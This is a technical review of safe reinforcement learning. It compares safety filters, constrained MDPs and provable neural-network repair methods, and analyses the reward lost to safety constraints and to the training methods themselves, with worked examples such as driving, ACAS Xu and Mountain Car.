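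The best policy needs little randomness. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) cites a 1999 book by Eitan Altman for the result that some optimal policy needs no more random actions than there are constraints. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with $K$ limits on long-run average cost, a policy never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states. For discounted returns, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that $M$ constraints require at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy uses.

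For a finite problem, the reason comes from counting the variables in a linear program. The variables are the values of the occupation measure, one for each state-action pair. The program has one equation for each state, which balances arrivals against departures, and one condition for each safety constraint. If a linear program with $m$ such equations and conditions has an optimal solution, it also has one with at most $m$ nonzero variables. Every state the policy visits needs at least one action, so with $K$ constraints the policy from this solution uses at most $K$ extra actions. With one constraint, it randomizes between two actions in at most one state, which is S in the two-road example.

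Even one random choice may be hard to defend, because after an accident the owner would have to explain that the car had chosen the dangerous road at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* identifies autonomous driving as a field where such randomness raises accountability problems. If the car may not randomise, its best return under the 10% limit is −5, so the permitted risk does not improve its return. The post also proves that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard.

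Another odd consequence of limiting average cost is that the reward lost can depend on where trips begin. The post's example has two states, left and right, and only the first step counts. A trip that starts on the right earns a reward of 1 and a safety score of 1. On the left, the policy can move right for a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1, or stay put for a reward and safety score of 0. The average safety score must not be negative.

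- If half of all trips start on the left, the policy can always move right, and the constraint costs nothing.
- If 80% start there, the policy can move right on only a quarter of those trips. The average reward is 0.4 instead of 1, so the price is 0.6.
- If every trip starts there, the policy can never move, and the price is 1.

The operator of a fleet could therefore change the price of a constraint just by sending the cars out from different places.

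A hard constraint only removes unsafe actions from each state, which leaves an ordinary decision problem with fewer actions. If the problem is finite, a single deterministic policy is therefore best from every recoverable state.

### Why the nearest safe action may be a poor one

Many filters replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that the resulting policy is generally not the best safe policy if training did not account for the filter. Suppose an obstacle blocks the road and the policy proposes to drive straight. Steering at least 8 degrees left or at least 10 degrees right would avoid it. The filter picks 8 degrees left because that is closer to the proposal, even if the left lane is full of slow traffic and the right lane is empty.

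Gros and colleagues suggest choosing the safe action with the best long-term value instead. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. They prove that if $Q$ is accurate for all safe actions, choosing the safe action with the highest $Q$ in every state gives the best safe policy. (They work with costs, so their version picks the lowest.)

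This works only if "as well as possible" means "as well as possible while staying safe". At S, the old policy's $Q$ for going to A is −3, which is the return if the car then drives through H. The $Q$ for the separate road is −5. A filter that uses these old values will send the car to A, where it must take the detour because H is forbidden, for a return of −7. Under the constraint, the $Q$ for going to A is −7, so the car takes the separate road. An owner who wants the best safe policy therefore has to learn the values again under the constraint, even if the old policy's values were exact.

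A better choice of override can't remove this loss either. When the filter intervenes, the planner that Banerjee and colleagues add to it looks for the best way to continue, but at A the only safe way is the detour. The loss comes from the earlier decision at S, where safety didn't require the filter to intervene.

Training with the filter in place can correct that decision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. The learner can treat the filter as part of the environment, so it proposes an action and observes the result, or as part of the policy, so the corrected action counts as the policy's own.

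If the filter is part of the policy, the learner has to allow for the filter's effect on its actions. For a policy without randomness, Gros and colleagues derive the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\;M(s)\;\nabla_a A(s,a)\big],$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the corrected policy, evaluated at the corrected action $a$. The matrix $M$ removes the directions in which the filter prevents any change. For example, if the filter is capping the car's acceleration but leaves the steering free, a proposal to accelerate harder has no effect, and $M$ keeps only the steering part of the gradient. If the filter determines the action completely, $M$ is zero and the policy can learn nothing from that state. Training that leaves out this correction can settle on a worse policy. Gros and colleagues don't estimate how much worse, since it depends on the problem.

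### Training under a perfect filter

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment and ask whether training can then reach the best safe return. Their answer is a theorem about perfect filters, which replace an action only when it could take the system out of the largest feasible set. The theorem makes three claims for training under such a filter:

1. Every trajectory stays safe, during training as well as afterwards.
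2. An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary decision problems also converges with the filter in place.
3. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered environment, then with the same filter attached it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return in the real one.

The proof of the last claim compares what a learner can achieve in each state. Write $\phi(s,a)$ for the action that the filter carries out when the policy proposes $a$. For any estimate $V$ of future return,

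$$\max_{a}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}=\max_{a\ \text{safe}}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state after the action carried out. The two sides are equal because the filter can output every safe action and no others. Repeating this calculation gives the value of the best policy, so the best return in the filtered environment equals the best safe return.

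The theorem requires the filter's substitute actions to be safe, but they don't have to be good. Even if a perfect filter braked hard every time it intervened, a policy fully trained with it would still do as well as the best safe policy, because it would learn to propose better safe actions itself. This guarantee doesn't apply if the filter is added after training, because the policy hasn't been trained to avoid the filter's interventions.

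The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Every training episode starts in the largest feasible set, which must not be empty.
- The environment, the reward and the filter don't change over time, and rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists and the owner has it.
- For convergence, the algorithm's usual conditions must still hold with the filter on. In particular, the learner must explore enough.

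There are also technical conditions on the sets and functions involved.

The requirement that the filter be perfect is the hardest to meet. A filter that is too cautious creates an excess loss of its own. If a filter in the two-road example wrongly treated the separate road as unsafe, the best return under it would be −7, and no amount of training could recover the lost 2 points. In the abstract, Oh and colleagues claim their result for a "sufficiently permissive" filter, but the theorem covers only one that permits every safe action.

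Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments. In the Goal task, a small wheeled robot has to reach a target without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it has to drive round a circle as fast as possible without crossing a wall. The robot's observations have 72 dimensions in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, too many to compute the largest feasible set exactly, so the team trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates whether each state is safe.

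They built two filters from these. The value-based filter uses the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter, a form of model predictive shielding, simulates up to 100 steps and treats a complete stop as the safe resting state. They compared the two filters with CPO and with ordinary training in which a violation ends the episode, using five random seeds for each method.

| | Violations in training | Return in Goal | Return in Circle |
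|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None | About the same as ordinary training | Highest |
| Value-based filter | Some, but fewer than CPO or ordinary training | About the same as ordinary training | About the same as ordinary training |
| CPO | Most in Goal, second most in Circle | Much lower at first, the same after longer training | Very low at first, about the same as ordinary training after longer training |

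This is good evidence that a filter needn't hold a learner back. In Circle the rollout-based filter also sped up training, and Oh and colleagues suggest that it kept the robot from wasting time on dangerous driving. But the violation counts exclude the fallback policy's training, which took two million steps, compared with 100,000 for the Goal task and 150,000 for Circle. The rollout-based filter also isn't perfect in the theorem's sense, because it permits only actions from which one particular fallback can stop the robot. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the filter's high returns, which are an experimental result, although its zero violations do follow from its design.

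The experiment also doesn't measure how much reward a policy must give up to satisfy the constraint. Ordinary training ended each episode at the first violation, which strongly discouraged violations because the robot lost all later reward. Oh and colleagues didn't train any policy that could earn reward by breaking the rules. The reduction in reward may well be small in these tasks, because the circle lies inside the wall and the shortest path to the goal often misses the pillars. Where a filtered policy earned more than an unfiltered one, the unfiltered policy can't have been the best available, since adding a constraint never raises the best possible return.

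Oh and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and performance "is not inherent", and they present their theorem as correcting a common misconception. The theorem refutes the claim that filtering must produce a worse policy than other ways of enforcing the same constraint, but the constraint itself can still lower the best achievable return. In the two-road example, training under a perfect filter earns −5, the best safe return, which is 2 points less than the car could earn by driving through H. Gros and colleagues, whose paper they cite as one source of the common view, were mainly describing the additional loss from training that ignores the filter, so the two results are compatible. Separating the loss due to the constraint from the loss due to the training method would also help with reports that safety training makes language models worse at reasoning.

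### Separating price from excess loss in experiments

In a realistic task nobody knows the best safe return, but experiments can still put limits on the two losses. The best safe return is at least as high as the return of any policy that meets the constraint. If one safe policy earns less than another, the shortfall is excess loss.

In Zhou and colleagues' Mountain Car test, both repaired policies obeyed the speed rule, but naive repair added 5.5 steps and minimal-deviation repair added only 1.1. At least 4.4 of the steps added by naive repair were therefore not needed to obey the rule. If the original policy was close to optimal, obeying the rule requires at most about 1.1 extra steps.

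A penalty can also give a lower bound on the reward lost to the constraint. If the penalty for entering H in the two-road example is 1, the best penalised return is −4, from the short road. A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so its return can't exceed −4, and the loss is at least 1. A penalty of 2 raises this bound to 2, the true loss. The method is less reliable in larger problems, because it needs the best policy for each penalty and training may not find it.

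*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) reports an experiment with a large excess loss. A simulated car can park in any of four spaces, and its policy proposes a manoeuvre for each, weighted by how strongly it prefers that space. Jun and Joa compared three filters that each plan two seconds ahead. One corrects only the manoeuvre with the highest weight. Another corrects all four separately and picks the result with the best short-term return. Jun and Joa's own filter looks for a single safe path that fits the whole weighted set, so it can switch to another space if the preferred ones are blocked.

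| Filter | Return, preferred side blocked | Parked | Return, preferred side open | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-weighted manoeuvre | 213 | 0 of 50 | 382 | 50 of 50 |
| Four separate corrections | 271 | 0 of 50 | 345 | 17 of 50 |
| Whole weighted set | 366 | 50 of 50 | 360 | 49 of 50 |

None of the filtered cars hit anything. The unfiltered policy earned 528 from the same starting points with no obstacles. With the preferred side blocked, the filter that corrected only one manoeuvre earned 315 points less. At least 153 of these points were excess loss, because another filter earned that much more under the same constraint. If 528 is close to the best possible return without obstacles, the constraint itself accounts for at most about 162 points of the loss. The single-manoeuvre filter kept the car safe by stopping it at the wall, so someone who tested only that filter might have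 concluded that the constraint made parking impossible.

No filter was best in both layouts. When the preferred side was open, correcting the highest-weighted manoeuvre earned the most reward, so the filter that considered the whole set had an excess loss of at least 22.

Jun and Joa also prove what they call a performance–safety trade-off, a limit on how far the filtered policy's return can fall below the original's. The limit applies to the total loss, so it doesn't separate avoidable loss from the loss the constraint requires. It also grows with the KL divergence between the two policies. That divergence is infinite for the filter they tested, because the filter selects a single path while the original policy spreads its probability over a continuous range. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit for that filter.

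### When interventions are rare

Zhou and colleagues limit the total loss in terms of how often the safety controller intervenes. They assume that the original policy is optimal without the constraint and that each state on a trip of $H$ steps has a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_1$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_3$ be the probabilities that the controller intervenes at least once, at least twice and at least three times on a trip. Their Theorem 1 states that adding the controller increases the expected total cost by at most

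$$\epsilon_1H+\epsilon_2(H-1)+\frac{\epsilon_3(H-1)H}{2}.$$

Suppose a trip has 100 steps and the three probabilities are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The limit is then $5+1.98+49.5$, or about 56. A controller could add at most 100 to a single trip, so this limit would allow a controller that intervenes on one trip in 20 to cause more than half of the greatest possible loss.

A simpler argument gives a much lower limit. Imagine each trip twice, once with the controller and once without, from the same starting state and with the same chance events. The two versions are identical until the controller first intervenes. On 95% of trips it never does, so the costs are equal. On the other 5%, the costs can differ by at most 1 at each of the 100 later states. The expected increase is therefore at most

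$$\epsilon_1H=0.05\times100=5.$$

This argument doesn't depend on the second and third probabilities, or on the assumption that the original policy is optimal. Theorem 1 gives a higher figure because its proof counts the loss of the rest of the trip repeatedly, although a trip can be lost only once. If the controller intervened at least three times on every trip, the theorem would allow an increase of 5,149, more than 50 times the largest possible increase.

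Without more information, 5 is also the best possible limit, because the controller might intervene on the first step and send the car from a road with zero cost to one with a cost of 1 at every later step.

The simpler limit can also limit the unavoidable loss, which is the reward that even the best safe policy must give up. If the controller always keeps the car safe, the best safe policy earns at least as much reward as the original policy with the controller attached. When the original policy is optimal without the constraint, the unavoidable loss and the excess loss therefore add up to at most 5. If a good policy rarely needs correcting, the constraint can't reduce its average reward by much, even with a clumsy controller. In the two-road example the controller intervenes on every trip, so this argument doesn't show that the loss is small.

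For a fixed $\epsilon_1$, the simpler limit grows in proportion to $H$, whereas the limit in Theorem 1 can grow with $H^2$. The simpler limit also grows with $H^2$ if the owner knows the intervention rate per step instead of per trip. If the controller intervenes with probability at most $e$ at each step, the chance of at least one intervention is at most $eH$, and the expected increase is at most $eH^2$. With $e=0.0005$, that is 5 for a trip of 100 steps and 20 for one of 200. At 2,000 steps the limit is 2,000, which is the most a trip could lose anyway, so a low intervention rate no longer puts a useful limit on the reward lost to safety.

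## Whether a local change stays local

If a repair leaves 95% of trips exactly as they were, it can lower average reward only by a limited amount, whatever it does to the other 5%. Much of the case for repair depends on expecting most trips to stay the same. But people who call a repair small may mean that it changes few weights, few actions or few trips, and a repair can be small in one of these ways and large in the others.

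### Weights, actions and trips

A repair has weight locality if it changes few of the network's parameters, output locality if it changes the policy's action in few states, and trajectory locality if it changes few trajectories.

Changing only a few of a policy's weights can still change its output everywhere. Suppose the last weight in a steering network scales the whole output. Raising that weight from 1 to 1.1 makes every turn 10% sharper, whether the road is icy or dry.

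Output locality does not imply trajectory locality either. Suppose every trip starts at the same depot, and a repair changes the action in a single state so that the car waits one step at the depot gate. On a 100-step trip, the policy acts differently at only 1% of steps, but every trip changes. The car also reaches each later junction slightly late, so it meets different traffic and may enter states where the original actions, which the repair left unchanged, were never safe. Comparing the old and new actions state by state would show only the change at the gate, which is harmless in itself, and would miss these later effects.

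A repair may change thousands of actions without affecting any trip, because no trip visits the states where those actions apply. A trip can also change and still end safely. Experiments on whole trips therefore tend to count outcomes. The repair rate is the share of previously unsafe cases that are safe after the change, and the retention rate is the share of previously safe cases that remain safe.

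### Repairing one layer with a linear programme

The best-developed work on local repair treats a network as a function from inputs to outputs and requires a proof that certain outputs are correct after the repair. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) does this by changing the weights of one layer.

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units are active, meaning their inputs are positive, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The network therefore divides its inputs into linear regions, each with its own formula.

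A single weight affects both the formula inside a region of inputs and the region's boundaries. In a small example from the paper, doubling one weight changes the formula for inputs between 1 and 2 and also moves that region's left edge from 1 to 0.5. An input can therefore switch to a different formula as a weight changes, which makes it NP-hard to repair even one layer of an ordinary network.

Sotoudeh and Thakur get round the problem by keeping two copies of the network. One copy keeps the old weights and determines which units are active. The other computes the output, and the repair changes only this copy. The regions then stay where they are, and the output at an input $x$ depends linearly on the weight changes $\Delta$ in the chosen layer:

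$$N'(x)=N(x)+J_x\Delta,$$

where $J_x$ records how sensitive the output is to each weight. A requirement such as "the output must lie between 0 and 2" becomes a pair of linear inequalities in $\Delta$. A standard solver finds the smallest $\Delta$ that satisfies them all, or proves that no change to that layer can. To cover a whole region of inputs, it is enough to impose the requirement at the region's corners, because the output is linear in between.

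Their worked example has one input $x$ between −1 and 2. The network outputs −0.5 at $x=0.5$ and −1 at $x=1.5$, but the owner wants an output between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Leaving out the parameters that the solution doesn't change, the conditions are

$$-1\le -0.5-0.5\,\Delta_1\le -0.8,\qquad -0.2\le -1-1.5\,\Delta_1+1.5\,\Delta_2\le 0.$$

The solution with the smallest total change is $\Delta_1=0.6$ and $\Delta_2\approx1.13$.

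The effect on the outputs is much wider. Before the repair, the output was $-x$ for inputs from 0 to 1 and −1 for inputs from 1 to 2. Afterwards it is $-1.6x$ in the first range and about $0.53x-1$ in the second. The smallest weight change that fixes two points therefore changes the output for every input above 0, which is two-thirds of the range. The output also jumps at $x=1$, from −1.6 just below to −0.47 just above, because the repair doesn't require the two formulas to agree there. If the output were a steering angle, the car would jerk whenever the input crossed 1.

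### The collision-avoidance test

ACAS Xu is a set of small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired one of these networks, which has seven layers and 13,350 parameters. It takes five measurements and picks one of five advisories. Before the repair, it had violated a safety property that allows only two of the advisories in a certain part of the input space.

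They could not repair that whole part at once, because software could compute the linear regions of a network this size only on two-dimensional sets. Instead, they repaired ten flat slices that contained violations. A linear programme can't express "either of two advisories", so at each corner they required whichever of the two the old network had ranked higher.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the network in two ways. One updated all the weights, and the other updated a single layer, penalised large changes and stopped early. They then tested each network on 5,466 violations outside the ten slices and on 5,466 points where the original network had been correct.

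| | Other violations removed | Correct outputs lost | Proof for the ten slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-programme repair | 5,176 | 0 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 5,250 | 650 | No |
| Fine-tuning, one of the last two layers, with penalty | 5,466 | Under 1% | No |

The first two rows are good evidence for provable repair. Ordinary fine-tuning broke almost 12% of the correct outputs in the test, and the repair broke none. But penalised fine-tuning removed every violation in the test set and did little damage, so most of the harm from ordinary fine-tuning came from letting every weight move freely. The weakness of penalised fine-tuning appeared on its own training points, where the number of errors rose from three in the old network to between 10 and 50. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 181.

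The choice of layer also matters. In the ACAS Xu network, the solver found a repair in the last layer and proved that no change to any other single layer would work. When Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an image classifier, changes to early layers did much more damage than changes to late ones. With 752 images to correct, repairing the best layer reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points, while fine-tuning reduced it by 13.4 or 15.4, depending on the settings.

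Their third test shows how much those settings can matter. The network had to recognise the handwritten digits in 100 chosen images under any amount of fog up to a limit. Fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.05 lowered accuracy on clear digits by 31.4 points, but a rate of 0.01 lowered it by only 3.2. Provable repair lowered it by 2.4 or 5.9 points, depending on the layer repaired. Fine-tuning at the lower rate also did better on new foggy digits, raising accuracy by 60 points, against 43 and 46 for the two repairs. It did not prove that the network would be correct at fog levels between those sampled, but an owner who wanted good average behaviour rather than a proof might have preferred it.

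All these tests count single outputs. The ACAS Xu test doesn't simulate encounters between two aircraft, so it measures whether changes to the outputs stay local but not how many flights would turn out differently.

### A patch for one linear region

Fu and Li (2021) argue in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* that any change to the existing weights can have effects far from the fault. Their method, REASSURE, leaves these weights unchanged and adds a small patch network that is active almost exclusively in the faulty linear region.

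The patch has two parts. One is a linear correction $p$, chosen so that the corrected output meets the requirement throughout the region and the largest correction is as small as possible. The other is a support network $g$, which equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it. In their example the two combine as

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(p+g-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-p+g-1).$$

Inside the region, $g=1$ and the formula reduces to $h=p$, so the full correction applies. Where $g=0$, both terms are zero as long as $p$ lies between −1 and 1, so the output does not change.

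Fu and Li's example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and requires an output between 0 and 2. In the faulty region the output is $3x_1+x_2-1$, which rises to 3 at the corner $(1,1)$. Their correction, $-(x_1+x_2)/2$, lowers the output there to 2, but it also lowers the output at $(0.2,0.4)$, another corner of the region, from 0 to −0.3, creating a new violation. The correction $(3-5x_1-5x_2)/7$ works at every corner, and its largest change to the output is no greater. The error is in the example and not in the method, which imposes the requirement on the whole region.

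Even the valid correction changes outputs that were already acceptable. At $(0.5,0.5)$ the old output was 1, and the new one is about 0.71. REASSURE can't correct only part of a region, so the output for any correct input that shares a region with a fault may change, although it will still meet the requirement.

The correction also fades out across a narrow border around the region. Without this border the output would jump, as it can in Sotoudeh and Thakur's method. Fu and Li prove that the border never causes a violation in a neighbouring region that met the requirement. The owner can make the border narrower, but the output then changes more steeply across it. A controller would then steer noticeably differently in two almost identical situations.

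The larger disadvantage is that a confined patch fixes only the faults it was built for and any others in the same region. In the ACAS Xu test, Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair also removed 5,176 violations outside the slices they repaired, a welcome side effect that a patch confined to the known faulty regions could not have produced. They cite theoretical results that the expected number of linear regions grows roughly as $m^n$ for a network with $m$ units and an $n$-dimensional set of inputs. With 100 units and five dimensions, $m^n$ is ten billion. If a fault extends over many regions, the owner has to find and patch each of them, or accept changes that reach beyond the known failures.

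Both methods also have the drawback of changing the network's architecture, one by giving it two sets of weights and the other by attaching patches. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) present a provable repair that keeps the original architecture. They report better efficiency, scalability and generalisation than either earlier method, in tests that include ACAS Xu. Better generalisation means that the repair fixes more failures beyond those used to make it, not that it has fewer side effects.

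Later work extends provable repair to larger networks. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) bounds the output in terms of the new weights, which again reduces the problem to a linear programme. The method is applied to image classifiers and to language networks that classify text as positive or negative. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) guarantees correct labels for a chosen set of images while trying to preserve the labels the network already gets right. Unlike a classifier's answer, a policy's action affects its next input.

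### Protecting the starting points that already work

The owner of a policy may care less about which outputs change than about which runs still succeed. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) look for a new policy that succeeds from as many new starting states as possible, under the constraint that it still succeeds from every state where the old one did. A solution always exists, because the old policy satisfies the constraint.

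They divide the starting states into small regions and run the old policy from 100 sampled states in each. A region counts as failing if any of these runs fails. It counts as protected if a verifier can prove that the policy succeeds from every state in it. Some regions are neither, because no sampled run fails but the verifier finds no proof.

The method then works on one failing region at a time, beginning with the one closest to success. It scores a policy by

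$$e=\text{average margin in the failing region}+\lambda\cdot\text{average log margin in the protected regions}.$$

The margin measures how comfortably a trip succeeds and is negative if it fails. The logarithm drops steeply as a margin approaches zero, so the score falls sharply when a protected trip comes close to failing.

To raise the score, Lu and colleagues use simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse result so that it doesn't get stuck. Each round has four steps:

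1. Add a little random noise to every weight.
2. If the score rises, accept the new weights. If it falls by $d$, accept them with probability $e^{-d/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is called the temperature.
3. Whatever the score, reject the new weights if any sampled trip from a protected region now fails.
4. Lower the temperature by 5%.

(The paper's formula has the opposite sign in the exponent, which would make the search accept every worse result.) The search accepts a drop of 0.1 about 90% of the time at the initial temperature of 1, and about 27% of the time after 50 rounds. Each repaired region joins the protected ones, so a later repair can't undo it without being noticed.

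Lu and colleagues tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds, and on Mountain Car with a time limit for reaching the top. They also ran the search without protection.

| | Underwater vehicle | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Failing regions before repair | 896 | 523 |
| Repaired, with protection | 730 (81.4%) | 123 (23.5%) |
| Repaired, without protection | 730 (81.4%) | 189 (36.1%) |
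| Regions with a proof before repair | 141 | 366 |
| Proofs lost, with protection | 0 | 0 |
| Proofs lost, without protection | 9 | 29 |

Protection had no downside for the underwater vehicle. In Mountain Car, it preserved 29 proofs but prevented 66 repairs. An owner who wanted the most successful trips overall might go without protection, but one who had promised customers that working cases would keep working could not.

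Lu and colleagues don't explain why the method did so much better on the underwater vehicle. Protection can explain only a small part of the gap, because even the unprotected search repaired just 36.1% of the failing regions in Mountain Car. A more likely reason is that the vehicle's failures were near misses, which small random changes to the weights have a better chance of correcting. In an average failing region, the vehicle's worst trip came 0.24 metres too close to the pipe, in a permitted band 40 metres wide. In Mountain Car, the worst trip in an average failing region stopped 0.37 units short of the goal, and the largest possible margin beyond the goal is 0.15.

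A policy can still succeed in a region that has lost its proof. The counts for the underwater vehicle imply that the unprotected search caused no new failures in the sampled runs, so the policy may still have worked in all nine regions that lost their proofs. In Mountain Car, the counts imply that at least 18 of the 29 regions did contain a failure afterwards.

Lu and colleagues state that their repair introduces no new errors, but this holds only for regions that the verifier could certify beforehand. Mountain Car began with 523 failing regions and the protected search repaired 123, which should have left 400, but they report 410. Since every region with a proof kept it, the ten new failures must come from the 11 regions that had shown no failure but had no proof, which the method left unprotected. For the underwater vehicle, the verifier could certify 141 of the 1,104 regions without an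 observed failure.

Replacing the random search with ordinary gradient steps, under the same rule against breaking protected trips, repaired nothing in either task. At every step size tried, the update made at least one protected trip fail. Anyone who retrains a policy and rejects harmful updates may therefore find no acceptable update in the gradient direction.

The random search adds noise to every weight, so its changes are not local in the weights and usually not local in the outputs either. The search preserves success in satisfying the constraint, but the repaired underwater vehicle may follow a different path from every starting point.

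### Editing only the states that can be recovered

Guan and Li, whose driving policy failed in 244 of 1,708 scenarios, aim to preserve the original policy more strictly. Their method, recoverability policy editing, keeps the original action in every state from which the original policy would stay safe (the feasible set). Outside this set, it changes the action only if the car can return to the set without an accident. The original policy can then take over again, so the correction only has to learn how to return.

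The edited policy is

$$\pi_r(s)=\pi(s)+g(s)\,\delta(s),$$

where $\pi$ is the original network with its weights frozen, $\delta$ is a learned correction and $g$ is a gate that is either 0 or 1. To build it, Guan and Li train three things:

- A network $F$ estimates whether the original policy will stay safe from a given state. Its training data are simulated trips, in which every state before a crash counts as unsafe, however long before.
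- A network $G$ estimates whether and how quickly the edited policy can get the car back to safety.
- The correction $\delta$ learns by reinforcement learning to bring the car back as soon as possible.

The gate opens when $F$ falls below 0.3 and $G$ is at least 0.1, and closes when $F$ rises above 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 should keep the gate from switching on and off at every small change.

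This design does not repair some states that another policy could handle. In a simple test with a motorway and a slip road, some positions on the slip road were safe under a suitable policy, but the method did not repair them because the car could not get from them to the part of the main road where the original policy worked.

In the red-light scenario described earlier, the gate opened three times, for 2.1 seconds in total. Guan and Li then reran the scenario, removing the three corrections one at a time. The car crashed when either the first or the second was removed. Without the third, it still got through, but its smallest distance from the other vehicle fell from 0.53 to 0.45 metres. So a change in action lasting less than a second determined how the whole trip ended. An owner wants a repair to have this effect, but a small mistake could cause a crash in the same way.

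The original policy was slowing down for a red light, but the edited policy sped up. The method rewards the correction only for returning to the feasible set, and it defines safety as avoiding collisions and staying in the drivable area, so its objective doesn't cover traffic lights.

For the full test, Guan and Li compared the edited policy with one trained by conventional reinforcement learning, which updated all the original network's weights.

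| | Original | Edited | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios repaired, of 244 | n/a | 117 (48.0%) | 111 (45.5%) |
| Safe scenarios kept safe, of 1,464 | n/a | 1,451 (99.1%) | 871 (59.5%) |
| Safe in total, of 1,708 | 1,464 (85.7%) | 1,568 (91.8%) | 982 (57.5%) |

The two methods differed by only six repaired scenarios, too few to favour either, but they differed greatly in retention. After reinforcement learning, the policy was more efficient but much less safe overall, and its scores for risk, comfort and compliance with traffic rules fell substantially. In the scenarios that were already safe, the edited policy's average scores all stayed within half a point of the original's on a scale of 100.

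Guan and Li describe their result as a 48% reduction in safety incidents. That figure includes the 117 repaired scenarios but not the 13 that became unsafe. Total incidents fell by 43%, from 244 to 140.

In theory, editing should break no safe scenario, because the gate stays closed throughout the original policy's feasible set. The real gate relies on estimates from $F$ and $G$, and it opened in 5.8% of the safe scenarios, or about 85. In the other 1,379 or so, the edited policy gave exactly the original outputs from start to finish, which is full trajectory locality. The 13 new failures must therefore be among the 85. About 15% of the safe scenarios in which the gate opened thus ended in an accident, and the total stayed low only because false alarms were rare.

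The gate never opened in about 42 of the 244 unsafe scenarios. It opened in the other 202 or so, and the correction saved at most 117 of those. A better alarm could therefore help with some of the remaining failures, but more than half of them occurred even though the correction had been active.

The edited policy operates much like a filter, but it also has features of a repair. $F$ takes the original network's internal features as input, so the method won't work if the owner can't see inside the policy. The correction is also trained for one particular policy and guides the car to states that policy can handle, whereas a typical filter guides it to any state known to be safe.

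The baseline was retrained only on failed scenarios, which limits what the comparison can show about retraining. The edited policy trained on the same scenarios, but its gate protects its behavior in all others. Guan and Li describe no replay of safe scenarios for the baseline and no penalty for moving away from the original policy, although their introduction lists such penalties, and training losses that preserve earlier abilities, as common ways to limit forgetting.

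The experiment therefore shows that updating every weight on failures alone can ruin a good driving policy, but not that retraining must do so. A baseline trained on both safe and unsafe scenarios, with a penalty for deviation, would show how much of the 39.6-point gap in retention comes from the gate and how much from the training data.

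## What repair and retraining cost to compute

Many papers present repair as a way to avoid the heavy computation of retraining. Whether repair takes less computation depends on which steps are counted. The policy's owner has to find the violations, compute a change, check the result and then run the corrected system, and a method that reduces the computation for one step can increase it for another.

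### Finding failures and checking the result

Finding the violations takes the same amount of simulation whether the owner then repairs or retrains the policy. If one trip in 1,000 ends in a crash, it takes about 3,000 random trips to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Checking the new policy takes about as many, because the owner needs roughly 3,000 trips without a crash to be 95% confident that the crash rate is below one in 1,000. On the roundabout that Zhou and colleagues used, a trip lasts about 12 seconds, so 3,000 trips take about ten hours of simulated driving.

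Their own stopping rule, which is to stop after one round without interventions, takes much less computation. On the roundabout, a round was ten trips. If trips are independent, a policy that still needs an intervention on one trip in five has an 11% chance of meeting this rule in any given round.

A local repair can take less computation to check than retraining. In Guan and Li's method, a trip goes exactly as before unless the gate opens, so the owner can run the gate on recorded trips and simulate again only those in which it opens. That would have been about 287 of their 1,708 scenarios, or 17%. After retraining, the owner would have to simulate all 1,708 again.

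### Why the smallest repair is hard to find

The clearest results on how much computation a change takes concern reachability games. Suppose a car has to reach a goal on a finite map. In some states the car chooses the next move, and in the others the surrounding traffic does. Finding a winning strategy from scratch is easy, because the work grows only polynomially with the size of the map. The algorithm starts with the set of goal states. It then adds every state from which the car can move into the set and every state from which all of the traffic's moves lead into it, and repeats this step until nothing changes.

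Repairing a losing strategy with as few changes as possible is much harder. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* proves this problem NP-complete by a reduction from feedback vertex set, which asks for the fewest junctions to remove from a network of one-way roads so that no one can drive in a circle. The proof turns the network into a game. At each junction, the car can either leave for the goal or drive on, in which case traffic determines the next road. The losing strategy always drives on, so traffic can keep the car in a loop forever. A repaired strategy leaves at some junctions, and it wins exactly when every loop contains at least one of them. The smallest repair is therefore the smallest set of junctions that breaks every loop.

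Suppose one loop runs through junctions A, B and C, and another through A, D and E. A strategy that leaves at every junction wins and is easy to find, but it changes five states. Leaving only at A also wins and changes only one state. The smallest set of changes is easy to see on a map of five junctions, but no known method finds it efficiently on every large map.

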